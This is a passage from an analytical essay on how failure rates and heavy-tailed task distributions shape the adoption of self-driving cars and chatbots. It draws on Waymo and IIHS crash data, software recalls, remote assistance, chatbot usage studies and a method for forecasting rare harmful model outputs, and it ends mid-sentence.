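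The commenter thought that many products become valuable only once their failure rate falls below some threshold, and gave three reasons. Some failures, such as car crashes, are unacceptable. Others are tolerable one at a time but add up, such as a car breaking down every 10,000 miles. And people can't build on a product that keeps failing. The commenter wouldn't use Google Docs if it had even a 0.1% chance of failing to save a document.

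The threshold needn't be sharp. In the commenter's illustration, a product might win 1% of its potential market at a failure rate of 0.1%, 50% at 0.01% and 99% at 0.001%. A simple curve fits these three points almost exactly:

market share = 1/(1 + (f/t)²)

Here f is the failure rate and t, now the failure rate at which the product wins half its market, is 0.01%. Reducing the failure rate from 10% to 1% is a great technical achievement, but on this curve it raises market share only from 0.0001% to 0.01%. The commenter added that a product whose failure rate falls below the threshold attracts investment, which reduces failures further and makes the product even more valuable.

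How long a company takes to reach the threshold depends on how quickly it can reduce failures. In his 2025 interview, quoted in *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, Karpathy described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He said each further nine takes about the same amount of work, and guessed that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly one every two years.

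Combining this pace with the commenter's curve gives the following timeline for two imaginary products. They start out equally unreliable and improve equally fast, but one market is strict and the other is tolerant:

| Year | Failure rate | Share of strict market (t = 0.01%) | Share of tolerant market (t = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1% | over 99.9% |
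| 6 | 0.01% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The product in the tolerant market succeeds almost at once. The other product is impressive in a demonstration in year 0, has almost no customers for four years, and then takes over its market in the next four. Both could have the same task domain, though someone who saw only the sales figures might conclude that the second product faced a much longer tail of rare cases.

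Nothing in the table requires a power law either, and Karpathy's remark that each nine takes the same amount of work fits poorly with one. In the missing-mass calculation, if frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with β = 2, each additional nine takes 100 times as much data as the company has collected so far. Each nine takes the same amount of new data only if all the case types are equally common, with no tail of rarer types.

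Karpathy may have meant engineers' work rather than data. A company with more cars and better tools could collect 100 times as much data without 100 times as much effort, so the remark doesn't rule out a long tail. But a long gap between a demonstration and a product is weak evidence for a long tail. A record of how the failure rate fell as the data grew would be much better.

Karpathy explains the gap by how much harm a failure can do, and he applies the same explanation to software. He coined the term "vibe coding" for letting an AI system write a program while barely looking at the code. If the program is just for fun, mistakes hardly matter. In serious commercial software, a mistake might expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Both kinds of programming can involve similar problems and the same AI system, but they have very different thresholds.

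A count of nines also needs a unit. A car that fails on 1% of trips has two nines per trip. If the average trip is ten miles, the same car fails on about 0.1% of miles and has three nines per mile. The choice of unit doesn't change how long the next nine takes, but it can easily mislead anyone who compares a car with a chatbot.

The law can also change a threshold. Wentworth pointed out in the same comment thread that regulation and lawsuits make companies pay for risks that would otherwise fall on other people, so rare failures that harm others also reduce a product's economic value. This works only when the risks are known and the law is effective. Otherwise a company may profit from releasing a product well before it is safe enough for everyone else.

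### The best attempt, the average and the worst

Some jobs have no such threshold, because their failures do almost no harm. Coey distinguishes jobs in which one success is enough, jobs in which one failure can be catastrophic, and jobs in which the result depends on performance across all the tasks.

Suppose an AI system finds a proof in one attempt out of 1,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%. Suppose another system fails on one case in 1,000, but any failure would be a disaster. The chance that it gets through 5,000 cases safely is 0.999^5000, or 0.7%. The first system is therefore very useful and the second is too dangerous to use, even though the second succeeds far more often.

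In mathematics, the best attempt matters most. Coey gives the example of research whose results are easy to check, where a single correct proof settles the problem. The famous open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 were of this kind. Once a proof passes the check, the earlier failures don't matter, because they used only time and computing power. Easy checking makes this possible, but a system that lacks a necessary idea could still fail every time.

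Coey gives chatbot safety as an example of a job in which the worst case matters most, because a single conversation that contributes to a psychotic episode can have terrible consequences. The same chatbot can therefore have a lenient threshold for clumsy emails and a very strict one for conversations with vulnerable people.

Coey also warns against using the worst case to judge how capable AI has become. AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others, so by the time a system's weakest skill matches a person's, its other skills will be far ahead. Anyone who waits until then to take AI seriously will have waited too long. A very capable system can still be unsafe for a particular job, so this warning is consistent with keeping a system out of a dangerous job until its worst failures are rare enough.

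Driving is Coey's example of a job in which performance across all the tasks matters. A self-driving car can reduce accidents by noticing things that no person would, as well as by avoiding mistakes that no person would make. Suppose human drivers have 100 equally serious crashes over some distance, 95 of them in ordinary situations and five in odd ones. A self-driving car that had 30 ordinary crashes and 20 odd ones over the same distance would halve the total, even though it crashed four times as often as people in odd situations.

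A commenter on *Value of the Long Tail* argued that an automated system should be better than people by every measure, and that a car's mistakes are acceptable only if they are far fewer than a person's and of the same kind. By that standard, the car in this example should stay off the road, even though using it would prevent 50 crashes.

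## Self-driving as the standard heavy-tailed job

Waymo's driverless cars have now driven far enough for their safety to be compared with that of human drivers, and they hurt people much less often in the cities where Waymo operates. The usual account of driving, that rare situations carry much of the risk and AI systems handle them badly, would lead us to expect them to hurt people more often. But the same cars have also driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and at least one software fix left the fault in place.

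### The crash record

In September 2026, Waymo released figures for 271.3 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77, so its cars' rate was 82% lower, a difference of 841 crashes. The reduction was 95% for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, but Waymo's cars had only about three of these, compared with an estimate of about 58 for human drivers.

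Waymo's benchmark starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo then raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did its own count. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government and counted the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash in which an airbag went off counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene did not (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash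 less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Both counts put Waymo well ahead, but they disagree about individual cities:

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's figures | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
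| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The two counts cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they needn't match, and IIHS had little data for Austin. But San Francisco is Waymo's best city by the company's own figures and one of its worst in the IIHS study. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the gaps between cities in the IIHS study may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes are police-reportable. In Waymo's figures, the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86. The percentage for a city therefore depends heavily on the estimate for its human drivers.

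Critics also object to comparing the cars with the average driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock write that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States and distraction in 10%. A car could beat this average just by avoiding crashes caused by impairment or inattention in ordinary traffic, even if it handled odd situations worse than people do. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

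About half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are of a very ordinary type, in which the front of one vehicle hits the back of another. Waymo's cars had 88 of these, compared with the 169 its benchmark predicts. The reduction was much larger for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404 and Waymo's cars had 15. Many of the rear-end crashes were probably other drivers' mistakes, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

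These figures don't show that rare situations cause most of the injuries, but they don't prove that the situations were ordinary either. A car may have braked for something odd that a person would have ignored, and surprised the driver behind.

A crash rate also leaves out everything that goes wrong without a crash. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026) make this point about passengers, whose ride can go badly even if the car never hits anything. The crash rate also omits traffic violations that don't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

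### What mileage can prove

An average over 271 million miles includes whatever strange situations the cars met, as often as they occurred. So on these streets, and with remote staff available, the tail added at most 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. This is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, which are far rarer.

Kalra and Paddock worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F, so the chance of getting through a mile safely is R = 1 − F. The chance of getting through n miles without a death is R^n. If F equals the human rate and R^n is only 5%, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had to be very lucky to manage n miles without a death. For a confidence level C, the necessary distance is

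n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With 95% confidence, that gives 275 million miles.

Waymo's total is close to this, but the formula applies only to a fleet that has killed nobody. Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test. A fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and a fleet with two would need about 580 million. Even a car five times as safe as a human driver would have a 45% chance of failing the test by causing at least one death in 275 million miles.

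Other questions take much more driving to answer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure that rate to within 20%. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. By February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars that drove over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that companies can't prove safety by test-driving before they release a car. It has held up well, since Waymo gathered most of its evidence after it opened to the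 public.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, one contributor objects to this reasoning. Nobody would build a car without many other precautions, the contributor argues, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The contributor also notes that if anything changes, some of the miles may not be relevant. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and the service area has kept growing.

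These calculations also treat every mile as independent, although all of Waymo's cars run similar software. Koopman warns that a power cut could confuse many robotaxis at once, and that companies need plans for hurricanes and earthquakes they haven't yet experienced. A fleet could have an excellent record for years and then suffer most of its losses in one night. Its losses would then have a heavy tail even if each car's ordinary crashes did not.

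### Faults that survive a fix

Koopman's 2026 essay defines an edge case as anything missing or underrepresented in a car's training data. Koopman's team once found that a vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included no rain or construction zones. Yellow raincoats aren't rare, so under this definition a common situation can still be an edge case for a particular car.

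The definition is useful to an engineer deciding what data to collect, but it makes the claim about tails hard to test. Koopman adds that any mistake a car makes is by definition an edge case, unless faulty equipment caused it. If so, "driverless cars fail on edge cases" can't be false, and it can't be used to predict which situations will cause trouble next. To test the claim without circularity, someone would have to count how often each situation occurs on the road before looking at where the car fails.

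Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo said it had finished installing a fix by November 17, 2025, and it formally recalled the software that December. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. The regulator said most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. By then, a school district's attempt to help train the cars had failed.

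Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so it plainly didn't remove the fault. But the fleet was growing quickly, so the fix could still have lowered the rate of incidents per mile even as their number rose.

It is also hard to call a stopped school bus a rare event, since buses stop on American streets every school day. Waymo had known about the problem for at least a year. The missing-mass calculations describe situations that nobody has met yet, but the engineers knew exactly which situation they had to fix. A defender of the heavy-tail account could reply that "stopped school bus" covers many types of case. For example, the stop sign on a bus applies only when its arm is out, and a crossing guard's hand-held sign follows similar rules. This is a fair point, but it again makes the length of the tail depend on the learner.

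The recalls of November 2026 also concerned familiar situations. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo issued two at once, one over cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says that the recalls covered 4,488 cars, the whole fleet, and that some of them had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

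Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department said three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs to enter construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

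Waymo's 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it reflects none of this. It may be accurate for those streets and still be a poor guide to freeways.

By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for. Koopman expects this, because more cars, miles and cities mean more exposure. But more exposure would produce more surprises even if the tail were short. To tell whether the tail is long, we would need to know whether the share of situations that are new is falling, and outsiders don't have the logs to calculate it.

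### Help from a distance

Koopman thinks the industry will probably not solve the tail in the foreseeable future. He considers it easily a decade's work, if it is possible at all, to train cars on enough edge cases that people would accept the risk from the rest. In the meantime, remote assistants supply the common sense that the cars lack. Koopman has no objection to this, but says that it depends on four conditions:

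- The car recognises that it needs help. Koopman considers this a huge technical challenge, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
- The assistant understands the scene, including what happened before the call. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
- The assistant has enough time to act and enough control over the car.
- The assistant seldom makes mistakes, because the car often can't detect them.

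The last of these has already failed at least once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that asked a remote assistant for help, relied on the incorrect information it received, and then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. All the companies that Markey's office questioned had assured it that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

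The same inquiry asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer. Waymo has published a staffing figure, which sets an upper limit on how often its staff can step in. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week. That comes to about 11,760 staff hours a week, or about a minute and three quarters per ride. If each request took 30 seconds, the staff could answer at most three or four per ride. If they were also busy only a tenth of the time, they would answer about one request for every three rides.

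This range is too wide to show how independent the cars are. But there are about 43 cars for every assistant on duty, so there can't be somebody secretly driving each one.

Remote help is also too slow for emergencies. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, and a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 270 metres in 20 seconds. Markey's office worries about the connection delay, which Waymo puts at 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At that speed the car would move only about three metres during the longer delay, so the time a person needs to understand the scene matters far more.

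Remote assistance therefore works best when the car can stop and wait, however rare the situation is. If a traffic light is broken, the car can stay stopped while a remote assistant looks at it, but if a trailer has overturned just ahead, the car has to brake by itself.

### Other explanations for the delay

A long tail is only one possible reason why self-driving took decades. At least four others could have caused much of the delay.

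One is the harm a failure can do, which is Karpathy's explanation. Human drivers are hard to match. At the rates in Kalra and Paddock's report, they go about 92 million miles per death and 1.3 million miles per reported injury. A car that caused an injury every 10,000 miles would seem flawless to most of its passengers, but its injury rate would be 130 times that of a human driver.

Starship runs small delivery robots that carry groceries along pavements at about walking pace. Like self-driving cars, they encounter dogs, roadworks and unpredictable people, but their failures seldom hurt anyone. By its own count, Starship had made 100,000 deliveries by August 2019, over a year before Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix, and 2 million by October 2021. This fits the view that the danger of failure causes much of the delay in self-driving. The comparison is rough, because pavements are simpler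 than roads and a slow robot can stop whenever its software can't handle a situation.

Another explanation is slow feedback. If failures are rare, it takes a long time to find out whether a change to the software has helped. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet has to drive 65 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that its crash rate is 20% below the human one. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would have needed three years to drive that far, while Waymo's fleet of early 2026 could do it in about four months. The wait depends on how rare failures are, not how varied, so it would slow a company down even if every crash were of the same type. Companies can partly avoid the wait by studying near misses and running simulations.

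Limited computing power probably matters less. A car has to carry its computer and power it from its own battery. One rough estimate from 2023 put Tesla's driving chip at 36 watts, which would use less than 1% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery over ten hours of driving. A system that drew a hundred times as much power would use about 65%, so a car can't simply run the largest AI models on board. But Waymo drove 271 million miles with the computers that fit in its cars, and better hardware alone wouldn't solve problems such as how to treat a closed lane.

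Regulation has affected where and when companies could operate. California once required a trained driver behind the wheel of every autonomous car on public roads, and its freeway ban removed part of Waymo's service overnight. Regulators are harder to blame for the delay as a whole, because they cited specific driving faults as the reason for the ban, and Waymo has recalled its software over similar faults.

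These explanations are compatible with a long tail, and we can't tell from the length of the delay how much each contributed. But the harm from failures has the best independent support as an explanation, because we can measure how safe human drivers are without looking at how long self-driving took.

### A forecaster's bets

People tend to explain the delay after the fact, so it is useful to look at a prediction that someone bet money on. In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that the public could use self-driving ride services in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, and that April he put the probability at 60%.

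Christiano lost them all, and by his own account only Phoenix clearly met the standard in time. Looking back, he thought he should have said 30–40%, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

We can infer less about his judgment from a dozen lost bets than it might seem, because they were all about the same event. Something with a 60% chance of happening fails to happen two times in five. He was also wrong more about the date than the direction. In July 2023 he guessed that ten of the 50 largest American cities would have a service in about two and a half years, and said he would accept an even bet on July 2028. With Waymo in 15 cities by August 2026, the 2028 date looks good, though some of those cities may not be among the 50 largest, and some services may not be open to everyone.

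The bets also complicate the common story that experts were wildly optimistic. Christiano recalls that almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. So some insiders knew in 2016 that the work would take longer than seven years. But he says they sensed barriers that they couldn't easily put into words, so their correct forecast doesn't show that the heavy-tail label had helped them. He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is much wider than it looks from outside, which could be true with or without a long tail.

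### Whether the tail was solved or removed

A company can reduce the harm from rare cases without making the car better at handling them. It can keep the service out of a place, which reduces the frequency of cases that occur only there to zero. It can also provide remote assistants, which lowers the failure rate on every case where the car detects that it needs help and has time to wait for it.

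Waymo has done both. The cities in its safety figures get hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. In effect, the company identifies many of the difficult trips beforehand and declines them. Wentworth's guess that an unreliable car would be worth very little depended on nobody being able to do that.

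But this can't be the whole explanation, because remote staff are too slow to prevent most crashes. When a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car, a Waymo has to react on its own, and Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than its benchmark predicts. Their skill also seems to transfer between cities. If every city had its own long tail of dangerous surprises, we would expect higher injury rates where the service is newer. Yet Austin, where it is newer, has the lowest rate of the five cities, at 0.52 per million miles. This evidence is thin, since the Austin figure comes from only about 11 crashes.

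The most useful missing number is how often the cars request help per mile in the same area, from year to year. A falling rate would suggest that the cars were learning to handle rare situations themselves. If the rate stayed flat while the fleet grew, people would still be handling those situations for them.

The remaining part of the job is still worth doing. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, although nearly half of the miles carried no passenger. So a car doesn't have to manage every rare case alone before people will use it in large numbers. It is harder for a company to add back the cases it had left out. Waymo did this when it took its cars onto freeways, and California ordered them off again over problems with construction zones and a police car that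 was slowing traffic.

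## Whether chatbot queries are light-tailed

The investor Martin Casado has co-written arguments for both sides of this question. In 2020, Casado and Bornstein considered self-driving a more manageable long-tail problem than a chatbot that receives very varied questions. In *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, Casado and Wang (2023) used self-driving as their extreme example of a job with an expensive tail, and chatbots as an example of AI that had largely avoided the problem.

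### Two opposite answers

Casado and Wang give the usual reasons for calling chatbot queries light-tailed, though they don't use the term. Many users want a story or companionship, and such requests have no formally correct answer. Code can be wrong, but the user reads it and asks for changes, so the AI company doesn't have to hire people to catch the mistakes.

| | Chatbot queries | Driving |
|---|---|---|
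| Casado and Bornstein, 2020 | Heavy, if questions vary greatly between customers | Long-tailed but manageable, because one model can serve most users |
| Casado and Wang, 2023 | Mostly light, because users can tolerate or correct a bad answer | Heavy, because even rare mistakes are unacceptable |

Both essays could be right, since the earlier one is mainly about frequency and the later one is mainly about loss. Chatbot queries could resemble the stamp catalogue, with thousands of rare case types and little harm from a mistake in any of them.

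The 2023 essay also shows why a single label doesn't fit all chatbots. Casado and Wang list customer-service bots and self-driving cars among systems that should never give wrong answers. They also name therapy and legal work as growing uses of generative AI, where a mistake can do far more harm than writing a dull story.

Others have emphasised the range of things people can ask. Two researchers writing in Communications of the ACM say language models are inherently open-ended, so no one person is likely to think of everything worth testing. They had been considering such tests, including simple arithmetic, for three years before they thought to check whether the models could count. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus claims that more complicated domains tend to have more unanticipated outliers, and predicts that all-purpose virtual assistants will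 repeat the troubles of driverless cars.

These are good reasons to expect surprises. But even though people can type anything into a chatbot, they might mostly type the same few things, so we need to look at what they actually ask.

### How concentrated the queries are

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorted conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude into tasks from O\*NET, an American list of the tasks in each occupation. It analysed the Claude.ai website separately from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. In both cases, use roughly followed a power law. The least-used 80% of task categories made up 12.7% of use on the website and 10.5% through the API.

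Appel and colleagues summarise this with the Gini coefficient, which economists often use to measure income inequality. To calculate it, we rank the categories from least to most used and plot the share of total use that comes from the bottom 10%, the bottom 20% and so on. If people used every category equally, the plot would be a straight diagonal line, and with unequal use the curve falls below that line. The coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. It is 0 when use is equal and close to 1 when one category out of many has nearly all of it. The coefficient for Claude was 0.84 on the website and 0.86 through the API.

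These numbers show that use is very concentrated, but a high Gini coefficient is compatible with either a large tail or a small one. We can see this from the two bicycle repair shops. If the common types are equally frequent and each odd job is of its own type, the coefficient is the rare types' share of all types minus their share of all jobs. The first shop has 200 rare types out of 205, and they bring in 20% of its jobs. The fleet shop has 20 rare types out of 25, and they bring in 2%:

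- First shop: 200/205 − 0.20 = 0.78
- Fleet shop: 20/25 − 0.02 = 0.78

The coefficients are the same, although the first shop gets ten times as many odd jobs. Likewise, we can't tell from Claude's coefficients whether the tail is large enough to matter. The 12.7% figure is more useful, since it means that about one website conversation in eight fell into the bottom 80% of categories.

Even that figure could understate the tail, because the categories are broad. One of them, modifying existing software to correct errors, covers many bugs that have little in common. The data also omit the rarest cases, because a privacy filter removes groups with fewer than 15 conversations from a sample of a million. The plot showing the power law includes only tasks that make up at least 0.1% of use, so, like the fit for *Moby Dick*, it is weak evidence about rarer tasks.

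A more basic difficulty is that people mostly bring a chatbot the tasks they think it can do. Appel and colleagues point out that a task may be rare because few people need it, as with negotiating circus contracts, or because something stops people from using Claude for it. Searching databases and other sources grew from 0.03% of use to 0.49% by August 2025, probably because Anthropic had given Claude a web search tool that March. Internet and library research grew 90-fold, from 0.003% to 0.27%, and people's need for research surely didn't grow that much in a few months.

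Some chatbot queries may be light-tailed because users have learned to avoid whatever the chatbot does badly, so data on chatbot use is a poor independent test of the claim that chatbots succeeded because their queries are light-tailed. The mix of queries can also change as chatbots spread. Appel and colleagues found that over half of Claude's use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, and that countries with more use per person tended to have a wider variety of tasks.

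### How many kinds of query there are

The shape of the distribution also depends on how many categories researchers use. Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025), in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, sorted the same 182,330 conversations at three levels of detail. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. If we give each conversation one category, the averages are as follows:

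| Level of detail | Number of categories | Average conversations per category | Average in a test of 5,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 28 | 6,512 | 179 |
| Subtopics | 455 | 401 | 11 |
| Keyword categories | 14,482 | 13 | 0.3 |

A developer who tested 5,000 conversations would probably cover every topic well and miss most of the keyword categories. (Conversations can belong to several categories, so the true averages are somewhat higher.)

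Zhang and colleagues also removed near-duplicate conversations before sorting. This suits their purpose of building a test for AI systems, but it removes some of the routine requests that would make the distribution look light-tailed. Even with a fixed list of categories, human annotators who labelled 100 conversations by topic reached only moderate agreement.

With fewer categories, a few large ones dominate. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. They sorted the users' messages into 24 categories and merged these into seven. On average, 39.6% of requests sought information, 12.4% sought technical help, and 19.0% were classed as other or unknown. The chatbots differed a lot, with seeking information making up 34.2% of requests on ChatGPT and 63.3% on Perplexity, which specialises in web search.

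Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, recruited 1,058 people to do everyday tasks they chose themselves with a chatbot. None of the seven broad topics dominated their 2,155 conversations. Nine of the 36 subtopics each made up more than 5% of the data, and together they made up at least 45%.

The large categories can contain long tails. "Seeking information" includes asking for the capital of France and for the birthday of an obscure poet, and language models are much worse at rare facts than at common ones. But for a model that writes well, emailing a landlord about a broken boiler is practically the same task as emailing a choir about a lost tambourine.

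The claim that most queries are routine is plausible for the kinds of help people want, such as writing, explaining and fixing code, but much less so for the subjects they want help with. Which of these matters depends on how much a chatbot's success with one subject carries over to another. Counting topics can't measure that, even across many conversations.

### What a bad answer costs

Casado and Wang's argument about loss is easier to test. If it is right, we should find that people mostly ask chatbots questions that don't matter much, or check the answers to questions that do.

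Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, which Anthropic had sampled at random from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, an AI model read the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups. The model considered how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see the result and how much harm it could do. It then gave the task one of four levels:

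| Level | Description | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private, with no lasting consequences | 20% |
| Operational | Moderate stakes, and partly reversible or limited to a team | 24% |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo or has a large internal cost | 44% |
| High-stakes | Irreversible, or has a major public, financial or legal impact | 12% |

These shares appear to leave out the 34% of conversations that contained no task to act on. If so, about 8% of all conversations in the sample, or roughly 20,000, were high-stakes. About 24% of conversations about legal and financial guidance were high-stakes.

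The exact percentages may be unreliable because Shao and colleagues checked the AI model's labels for each measure against their own on only ten conversations. The labels matched only 56% of the time at first, so the researchers revised the model's instructions until all the labels in that sample matched. Ten correct labels would be weak evidence even with new conversations, because a model with 74% accuracy would get all ten right about 5% of the time.

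Still, more than half of the tasks were consequential or high-stakes, and that proportion would have to be very wrong for people to be using chatbots only for trivial things.

The evidence better supports the other half of Casado and Wang's argument. Shao and colleagues found some kind of friction, such as a misunderstanding or a mistake, in 49.7% of conversations, and users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of those. Users also took more care when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of users who took the answer unchanged fell from 21% to 13%.

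That 13% is lower but not negligible, since it means that in about one in 100 of all conversations, the task was high-stakes and the user apparently took the answer as it was. Some of these users may have checked or edited the answer later, which wouldn't appear in the logs.

We also can't tell from four levels whether the losses have a heavy tail. Suppose a bad answer is equally likely at every level. If the average loss doubles from each level to the next, high-stakes tasks cause 28% of the total loss. If it grows tenfold, they cause 72%, and if it grows a hundredfold, they cause 96%. The shares of conversations are the same in all three cases, so someone would have to find out what happened to people who followed bad advice, which is much harder than counting crashes.

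The argument about loss is weakest where nobody reads the answer. Appel and colleagues found that companies using the API delegated the task to Claude in 77% of cases, compared with about half on the website. The companies' software may then pass the answer straight to a customer or another program, with no user to reject it and ask again. Shao and colleagues left out the API and Anthropic's agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves, so their results provide little evidence about such uses.

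### A small share of a very large number

Some conversations are dangerous because of who is asking. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Yan and colleagues report that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. With 700 million users, the two shares come to 1.05 million and 490,000 people a week, though some people may be in both groups.

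These estimates cover how many people show signs of a crisis. They don't measure how often ChatGPT responds badly or show whether it caused the crisis. But they do show that an average failure rate can hide many serious failures. If the chatbot mishandled its conversations with 1% of the larger group, it would fail 10,500 people in danger every week, and its overall failure rate would barely change.

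A small trial could also miss the problem. If a company tried a new chatbot on 1,000 randomly chosen users for a week, there would be a 22% chance that none of them showed signs of suicidal planning. But a user in crisis, like a stopped school bus, is a situation that developers already know about, so they can write test conversations for it instead of waiting for real ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

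*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate how often a chatbot will misbehave in use from a test in which it never misbehaved. The method relies on a chatbot's ability to give different answers to the same query. A query that gets a safe answer on one attempt may get a harmful one once in 1,000 attempts, and this probability is more informative than a single safe answer.

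The method has five steps:

1. Choose a bad behaviour that a program can recognise, and collect a few hundred test queries.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the answer shows the behaviour. This can be done by asking many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
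4. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of queries score at least that high. For the third highest of 1,000, for example, the share is about 3 in 1,000. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

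The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest scores follow the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight far enough out in the tail.

Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000. Ten times as many queries have then reduced −log p by a quarter. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase reduces it by another quarter:

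| Number of queries | Forecast chance that the worst query gets a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1 million | 5% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

The worst single query isn't the only danger. If each query gets one answer, the probability of at least one bad answer is

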